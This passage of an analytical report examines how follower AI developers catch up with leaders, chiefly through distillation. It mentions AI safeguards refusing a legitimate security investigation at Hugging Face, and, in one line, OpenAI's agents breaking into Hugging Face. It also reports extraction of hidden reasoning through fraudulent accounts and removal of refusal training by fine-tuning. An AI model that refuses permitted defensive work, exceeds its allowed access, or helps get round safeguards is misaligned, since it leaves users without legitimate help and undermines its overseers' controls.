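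Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. It disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought well, and that the training needed relatively little data. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the rules for rewarding answers. It also hid the chain of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train on the reasoning it had invested in.

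DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI launched o1. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the launch, it released R1 with its weights and a paper. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale, and it already had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, and its own reinforcement learning procedure. It still had to find out what to reward. According to the paper, it was enough to reward the model for a correct final answer in the right format, without showing it any examples of reasoning. Trained this way, a first version went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, so for the final R1 DeepSeek first trained the model on some worked examples. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through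 a tree of possible steps, but neither worked well. Many outsiders had suspected that o1 relied on methods like these.

R1 did about as well as o1 on AIME and somewhat worse on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Several other developers had reasoning models within months.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably saved DeepSeek some time, though it's hard to say how much. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning procedure, and used it to improve a model's mathematics, in February 2024, seven months before the announcement, so it may already have done most of the work needed to build a similar model. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be a different kind of help.

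The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, one month after the first American export controls on advanced AI chips, had a broader effect. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe it as a shock to Chinese developers. Chinese commentators asked why their own industry had not got there first, five years after the government announced its plan for AI. News of a success can evidently redirect a whole country's developers, but we can't tell from this case how many months it saved them.

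### What developers publish now

In 2022 Cottier predicted with 70% confidence that the leading developers would publish less, and he was right. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design, data, training method or compute, citing competition and safety. Leading companies still publish long documents about new models, but these mostly cover test results and risks. Followers can learn from them what a model can do, but not much about how to build one.

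Leaders can also delay the news that a new model works. Noahpinion reports that Anthropic finished training the first Mythos model in January 2026, about three months before the public heard of it. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for a similar period, four months. If knowing that something works helps followers as much as the GPT-3 cases suggest, a few months of silence may protect a lead better than leaving the details out of a paper, though only until the company wants customers.

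Chinese developers publish much more. DeepSeek's V3 report describes the model's design, its training settings and the GPU hours used in the final run, although DeepSeek did not release the training data. DeepSeek's release of R1 encouraged others to follow. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a motive, according to Epoch AI. By April 2026, however, Alibaba was showing signs of returning to closed releases.

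This openness lets ideas flow from followers to leaders. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), one of DeepSeek's best-known methods, reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. For every earlier token in a text, a transformer stores a set of numbers that it uses to choose the next one, and in a long text these take up a lot of memory. MLA stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93% less of this memory than the company's previous model.

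Another method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The procedure has to know whether an answer was better or worse than the model usually manages on that question. A common approach is to train a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the usual score. GRPO has the model write a group of answers instead and compares each one with the rest:

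A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's score, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an A of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. The procedure adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely, and it needs no second network.

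Other Chinese developers soon adopted both methods. Moonshot built Kimi K2 with MLA, and Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen2.5-Math models. The American leaders don't say whether they use either method, so the evidence that they have adopted them is indirect. They could read the papers on the same day as everyone else, and they have more chips to try the ideas on. Chinese openness has helped Chinese followers keep up with each other, but it may have done less to close the gap with the leaders.

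Foreign access to Chinese models may not last. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, which gives an investor's view, notes that Western startups and researchers increasingly build on each new Chinese model. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, though they had not announced a final policy.

### Know-how that moves with people

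A paper about a model rarely mentions everything that went wrong in developing it. The people who trained the model know what to do when the error shoots up halfway through a run, which results from small experiments to distrust, and which promising ideas failed. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people haven't written down and sometimes couldn't. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser.

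Training a large language model seems to take a lot of know-how. Hardware failures forced Meta's OPT-175B team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, according to the project log Meta published. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that a newcomer needs enough compute to train the model several times, since the first attempt will probably fail. The researcher thought creativity mattered less than being able to understand and debug the training process. Know-how can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said her group spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before it trained GPT-NeoX-20B.

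Hiring a competitor's staff is the surest way to learn which approaches failed there. The law does little to slow this down in California, where several of the leading companies are based, because courts there don't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Engineers who take files when they leave are committing theft, but even those who take nothing will remember what failed.

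Anthropic is the clearest success. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, among them Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws. In the summer of 2024 its Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model available. Mistral had a similar start in France in 2023, with Arthur Mensch from DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta, where they had worked on the first LLaMA. It released a good small model within five months, but it had not reached the frontier by the end of 2025. Both companies' founders knew how to train a leading model, but Anthropic raised far more money for compute, which may well account for most of the difference.

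Meta's hiring in 2025 comes closer to a test of what people alone can add, because Meta already had plenty of chips. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users, it set up a new laboratory and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These offers are good evidence that Meta thought the researchers' knowledge was valuable. In April 2026, Epoch AI was still waiting to see whether the recruits would produce good results. Meta also kept buying chips, so even a very good model wouldn't show how much the new staff had contributed.

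Some researchers have taken their experience to China. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Meta. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead AI research, and later that year Tencent put Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, in charge of much of its work on models. But Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Noahpinion warns that the US government could push them out and squander part of America's lead.

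DeepSeek seems to have relied mostly on home-grown staff. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), a Hoover Institution study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone back to China.

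The Hoover study records where people were, but not what they learned there or how it affected DeepSeek's models. A year at an American university is also very different from a year on the team that trained GPT-4. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that a follower must hire from the leaders to come close to matching them. DeepSeek's engineers had been training their own models since 2023, and may have gained much of the same tacit knowledge by making the same mistakes.

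We can't tell from these cases how large the effect of staff movement is in months. That would require comparing similar companies that did and didn't hire from a leader, and too few companies have similar budgets. Epoch AI also points out that movement goes both ways, with some researchers leaving OpenAI for smaller companies like Mistral and others moving from universities and smaller laboratories to the leaders.

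### Suppliers in common

Developers also buy some of their training material from the same companies. Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor pay programmers, doctors, lawyers and others to write and grade examples. Newer suppliers sell reinforcement learning environments. Each has tasks, a simulated workplace (such as a copy of a web shop or an office program) and a checker that scores the result. Once a supplier has learned to make these for one customer, it can make similar ones for the next much more cheaply. The second customer then gets some of what the first learned about which tasks are worth training on.

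AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a secondhand account of how this kind of access could produce a regular lag. On this account, a follower can be months behind without being worse at research, because it has to wait for a leader's period of exclusivity to end before it can buy the same tasks, retrain its model and narrow the gap. For instance, if a supplier reserved a set of tasks for a leader for three months, and a follower then needed two more months to buy them and train on them, the follower would be five months behind in that skill.

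This could explain why several developers often improve at the same things at about the same time without copying one another. It's difficult to check, because contracts are confidential and buyers rarely say where their data came from. But customers do worry about what a shared supplier could reveal. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which also worked for Google and OpenAI. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, because companies in its position feared that Meta would learn their research priorities from the work they ordered. Their fear isn't evidence that Scale had passed anything on.

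## How much does training on a leader's outputs help a follower?

Anyone who can use a leader's model can save its outputs and train another model on them. Some analysts think this practice, called distillation, is the main reason Chinese developers stay so close to the frontier with so few chips. Others think it saves them money but not much time. Followers rarely say what they have collected, and most published figures come from the companies they compete with.

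### From probabilities to transcripts

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one that needed less computation to run. Researchers now call the large network the teacher and the small one the student.

Suppose the teacher reads handwritten digits. For each picture it gives every digit from 0 to 9 a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the student learns only that a certain picture shows a 2. The teacher's probabilities also show that this 2 looks slightly like a 3 and even less like a 7, which gives the student some information about all three shapes. But the teacher is often so sure of its answer that the other probabilities are almost zero and hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the scores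 by a number T, the temperature, before converting them:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

If the teacher's scores for the digits 2, 3 and 7 are 10, 5 and 4, and we ignore the other digits, a temperature (T) of 1 gives probabilities of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%, while a T of 5 gives 60%, 22% and 18%. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its softened probabilities match the teacher's.

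"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test in which a large network misread 67 of 10,000 handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning from the large network's softened probabilities. The smaller network was then trained the second way without any images of 3s. Once its resulting bias against answering "3" was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what they look like from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

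A developer that controls both models can do the same with language by matching the teacher's probability for every possible next token. An outsider normally sees only the tokens the teacher outputs. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method therefore doesn't work through an API. What people now call distillation is closer to using someone else's model to make training data.

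The follower takes prompts for a skill it wants, such as repairing faulty programs, sends them to the leader's model, and saves the responses. These may include the answer, some or all of the reasoning, and the actions the model took, such as opening a file or running a test. The follower discards responses that fail a check. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining responses token by token, as it did with web text during pretraining. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning.

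The data sets used for this training can be small. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

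A teacher model can also grade the student's answers, write practice tasks or clean up messy data. Lambert thinks most distillation is routine work like this, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

Much distillation is ordinary business. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for doing it, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorized use from adversarial distillation, which the original model's owner hasn't permitted.

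### What a copied solution saves

Reinforcement learning is slow when a model almost never succeeds. Under GRPO, DeepSeek's procedure, the model learns only from differences in score within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. A model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a correct answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. If the model is first trained on a teacher's solutions and its success rate rises to 20%, 97% of the groups will contain a correct answer.

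The leader has already paid for the long search that found the solutions its model outputs, and a follower can get them for the price of using the model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

Even with distillation, a follower must do most of the work of building a frontier model. It needs a strong base model, which takes a large pretraining run, and its own reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs trains the student to continue the teacher's text, but in use the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the student's own attempts, and Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the compute. The follower also has to build varied tasks and checkers that the model can't fool. Researchers have often found that training on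 a particular teacher's outputs made a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

A follower's own reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase the benefit of better copied data, at least in hacking. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study in which every training run began with the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers can normally see. OpenAI then measured how much more hacking ability the student gained from the teacher's exact reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, students that saw the exact reasoning generally did better than those that saw summaries. With larger computing budgets at test time, they kept this advantage after further reinforcement learning. OpenAI hides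 its models' reasoning and has an interest in showing that this matters, so an outside replication would be useful.

### DeepSeek's experiment with R1

The best public evidence on the size of the effect comes from a developer distilling its own model. For the release of R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own models. About 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other ordinary tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on these examples, without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained another copy of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of the examples.

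| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
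| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher), 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

For a model with 32 billion weights, training on the leader's outputs worked much better than reinforcement learning. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on each one twice, fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute Alibaba had used to pretrain the model.

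Skills transferred unevenly to the smallest model. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics, but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%. A model can learn a way of working through a problem from examples, but one with so few weights has little room for the chemistry and biology it also needs. The two smallest Qwen models had also been specially trained in mathematics before DeepSeek got them, so the examples don't fully explain their scores. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a later study in which a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on the 800,000 examples.

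Anthropic claims that distillation transfers skills more broadly. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because the model picks up general reasoning, but it gives no figures. Both results could be right, since a large student model that already knows the biology may only need to learn to reason about it.

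The experiment is less informative about building a frontier model. DeepSeek later reported that turning its V3 base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, including 5,000 to produce the examples. A follower that copied R1's reasoning could have skipped most of the other 142,000, worth less than $300,000 at $2 per GPU hour. But to match R1's quality, it would still have needed a base model like V3, which took 2.788 million GPU hours to train. In early 2025, distillation therefore let a follower skip about a twentieth of the computing.

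*China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use more than half their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. So followers can now copy the results of a much more expensive process than they could when R1 came out.

### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mainly targeted programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade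 answers against a marking scheme, which could supply scores for reinforcement learning.

Just Security reports that, at about the same time, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. Google also disclosed distillation attacks by Chinese firms, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026).

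By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

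These add up to about 190 million. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was 80 times its February total. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic had told the Senate in an earlier letter that Alibaba's campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges from April to June. Either the traffic surged during the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

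Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and showed customers Claude's replies. If so, some people who formed a good opinion of Moonshot's model, Kimi, were using Claude.

It's hard to convert the number of exchanges into an amount of useful training data. Lambert guessed that each exchange in the February campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would make 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, came to 20 billion. But a program that uses tools may send a new request at every step and repeat much of the earlier text each time, so the exchanges can overlap heavily. Also, not every exchange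 was used to gather new training data. Most of those that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai were used to clean reasoning that Z.ai had already collected.

OpenAI's published case is much smaller. It detected a campaign in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning and said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports a two-day peak of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI doesn't know whether all the users belonged to one group and said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Even if every request in those two days had worked, they would have produced 2% as many examples as DeepSeek used in the R1 experiment.

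In July, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including some collected by the Jamestown Foundation, and found that researchers linked to the military were widely using distillation. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a unit that couldn't send classified software to an outside model. The unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise computer code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and staff who specialise in preparing the data. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to bring cheaper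 AI into factories.

These documents are evidence independent of American companies' claims, and they leave little doubt that the practice is common. But most of the projects involve small, specialised models, so the documents don't show how much training on Claude or GPT outputs has improved the best Chinese models.

### The Chinese replies, and the accusers' interests

China's government has rejected the accusations, called American policy AI "hegemonism" and said that US firms do similar things. Moonshot denied in July that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but did not commit to anything specific.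 Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also argues that American companies have recast a widely accepted technique as theft and a security threat.

So the dispute is partly about whether developers have permission to train models on other models' outputs. Nobody denies that they do it, and American developers do it too. Before 2024, academics worried a good deal that it would break the terms of service. Lambert notes that no AI company took action against the smaller developers.

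The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they want the US government to act. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that Chinese developers have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, and it wants the government to close the loopholes and stop the distillation. The case for either measure would be weaker if Chinese progress depended mainly on China's own research. Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic linked accounts to companies, because Anthropic holds the records, though it says that in some cases other firms saw the same actors on their own services.

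*China increasingly depends on copying American AI* provides some independent evidence, reporting that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes even identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is suggestive but weak, because the web is now full of text written by American models, and any developer that trains on web pages will pick some of it up by accident. Anthropic's counts are probably roughly right, since it would take a considerable risk in naming seven companies on poor evidence. But the dispute is mostly about how much the companies benefited from the outputs they took, which the counts don't measure.

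### How many months is it worth?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published a much-discussed estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from their 16-fold disadvantage in compute, after counting what they rent abroad, and uses the past relationship between compute and capabilities to calculate that they should trail by about 13 months. It then uses the scarce evidence on distillation, such as DeepSeek's R1 experiment, to estimate that distillation reduces this lag by about 6.5 months. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the present gap at three to six months and cites a similar estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

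By the formula that relates lag to compute, distillation would have to make a follower's compute go four times as far to halve the lag, which is a lot to gain from skipping reinforcement learning. If a follower would otherwise spend half its compute on reinforcement learning and distillation replaced all of it, its compute would go twice as far. On IFP's assumptions, that would shorten the lag by just over three months. To make its compute go four times as far, the follower would have to save three-quarters of the compute it would otherwise need. That might be possible if copied data also spared it many failed experiments or let it reach a given level with a smaller base model.

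The R1 experiment supports the second possibility, but its scores are a shaky basis for estimating a multiple of compute. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47% on AIME after reinforcement learning and 73% after distillation, so distillation got it to a level that reinforcement learning alone didn't. But the early version of R1 that saw no worked examples scored 71% on the same test, and its base model had taken roughly as much compute to pretrain as Qwen's. Something other than pretraining compute made the difference, perhaps the larger number of weights or a better training run.

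DeepSeek also had an unusual advantage as a copier because it had R1's complete reasoning and could generate as much as it liked. Claude's and GPT's customers mostly see summaries of the reasoning, so they probably learn less from each example they collect. On the other hand, Alibaba allegedly collected almost 200 times as many exchanges as there were examples in the R1 experiment. These differences push the estimate in opposite directions, and no published experiment shows which matters more.

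IFP's estimate also doesn't account for the other ways followers catch up. If differences in compute alone would put followers 13 months behind and distillation saves them 6.5, the result already matches the measured lag of six to seven months. But followers also read papers and buy practice tasks that leaders used first. If these save time too, then either distillation saves less than 6.5 months or the lag without any help would be longer than 13. ChinaTalk prefers the second explanation and thinks that all forms of following together save slightly more than 6.5 months.

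Lambert thought that MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, especially if the developer had no process of its own for teaching some skill, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. He didn't think distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' abilities, partly because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, which Chinese developers do well and can't copy. He also doubted that anyone could easily express distillation's effect as a time gap. He was writing in February, when he had only the first set of counts, and his conclusion about DeepSeek no longer holds if the September figure of 12 million is right.

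There is also a case that the effect is small. Copied reasoning mostly helps to start reinforcement learning, and the large gains come afterwards, from the follower's own work. The early version of R1 shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without copied reasoning. American companies pay experts in mathematics, medicine and law to write their starting examples, and China has plenty of such experts. On this view, Chinese developers distil because it's much cheaper and less trouble than managing thousands of people, but they would manage without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly describes the motive as fixing a lack of data quickly.

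This argument assumes that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building tasks and checkers, and that a poor starting point matters little. OpenAI's study is some evidence against the second assumption, since the students that learned from exact reasoning stayed ahead after more training. A developer can try to make up for a poor starting point by generating many more attempts, but this takes chips, so it is harder for a Chinese developer than for a leading American company.

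Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate how much distillation has contributed from how much followers would lose without it. IFP's figure is mainly an estimate of the contribution. The loss should be smaller, because a developer that can't copy will hire experts, buy more data or spend more on reinforcement learning. A contribution of three to six months fits both the spending shares and the R1 results reasonably well. The loss might be only two or three months for a company with money and a strong base model, and more for one that has built its training around Claude. These are rough judgements, and a convincing experiment could change them a lot.

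Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the distillation campaigns were serious but didn't fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argued that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before restricting access to models.

ByteDance may provide a test of whether followers need to distil leaders' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. If ByteDance keeps pace with the Chinese developers that do distil, that would suggest distillation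 isn't essential. But ByteDance has far more money and chips than most of them, which could also explain its keeping pace.

Zhang's point about pulling ahead is reasonable but doesn't always hold. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than Opus, the largest Claude model, and suspects that much of Sonnet's ability came from versions of Opus. A student model can pass its teacher if its developer adds enough good data and training, but the extra ability can't come from the teacher.

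### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on protecting their models' reasoning. On 12 October, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, screens requests with a two-stage classifier, and bans, limits or charges persistent offenders. It has billed for some blocked requests since 24 September.

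OpenAI measured how often automated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning produced in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Both companies did their own testing. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques. An average success rate can also hide a single attack that works well, which a real attacker would use until the company noticed. Even if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, 1.5 million would still remain, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used in the R1 experiment. Many of those wouldn't contain usable reasoning, though, and bringing a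 large model close to the frontier takes far more data than improving a small one.

*China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that the defences might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests, but some legitimate developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions.

Copiers can also move to a less protected model. Z.ai tried to distil Claude Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Z.ai then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers, because it judged that both had weaker safeguards. A skill is therefore only about as well protected as the least protected model that has it. This is one reason the American companies now share information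 about distillation campaigns.

US government testers rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, but it was still six to seven months behind the best closed models, which is about the usual lag. If targeted distillation were enough to catch up quickly in one narrow skill, we might expect a shorter lag in hacking. But the lag could have been longer without distillation, so the result is hard to interpret.

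### What hiding the reasoning doesn't hide

Hiding a model's reasoning is a good defence against copying on mathematics problems whose answer is a single number, because a student model trained only on the answer "42" learns almost nothing about how to reach it.

Hiding a model's reasoning works less well for programming. Suppose a customer asks Claude to repair a program. Claude opens a file, searches for a function, changes two lines and runs the tests. When one fails, it changes another line and runs them again. These steps run on the customer's computer, so Claude has to send it a request for each one. ChinaTalk points out that companies can hide the reasoning between the steps, but hiding the steps themselves would make the product useless.

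A follower can record the whole sequence and run the tests itself to check whether the repair works. It can train a student model on the successful sequences, then train it further on the same problems with reinforcement learning. The follower doesn't need the hidden reasoning, although OpenAI's study suggests that the student would do better with it.

Programming also seems to be what followers have copied most. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in the February report were mainly about programming, and Alibaba's much larger campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, and that this may be the worst area in which to have weak defences. AI research consists largely of programming, so a model that programs well can help build its successor. It can also help with hacking.

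### Any effect on new models?

The Information reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that DeepSeek is now having to deal with the better-hidden reasoning. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which a source blamed partly on stronger safeguards, may be another sign of trouble. Tom's Hardware also says users seemed less pleased with Alibaba's Qwen 4 than with its earlier models, but it doesn't connect this with distillation, and a model can disappoint for many other reasons.

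It's too early to expect much more, because a developer can keep training on transcripts it collected before the defences were introduced, and those from the summer of 2026 numbered in the many millions. The first models to show a clear effect will probably be those that depend on training on the outputs of an American model released after September. By then the limits on renting chips abroad will be affecting the same companies, but it might still be possible to distinguish the two effects. A shortage of chips should hold a developer back in almost everything, while hidden reasoning should hurt most in mathematics and science and least in programming, where the American model's actions remain visible.

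## What changes when a model's weights are released or stolen?

A follower that gets a leader's weights has the leader's model the same day, while one that trains on the leader's outputs still has to build its own. The leader can no longer hide the model's reasoning, because whoever runs a model can read everything it writes. They can also see the probability of every possible next token, which makes the original 2015 form of distillation possible again.

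So far, published weights have mattered much more than leaked or stolen ones.

### What a copy makes possible

The developer of a closed model can look for misuse and stop it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example from September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic said it had banned and reported the accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

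Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. A model learns in training to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of doing so for Z.ai's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. OpenAI tested this risk before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than o3, one of its closed models.

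The safeguards matter more as open-weight models improve. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the hackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If they ran their own copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have stopped them by closing an account.

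Defenders also benefit from having copies of model weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further and sell the result. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, the American developer of the Cursor programming tool, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot. This saved Anysphere the cost of a large pretraining run. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw in that base model, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make Anysphere or anyone else delete the old one.

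### What the holder still lacks

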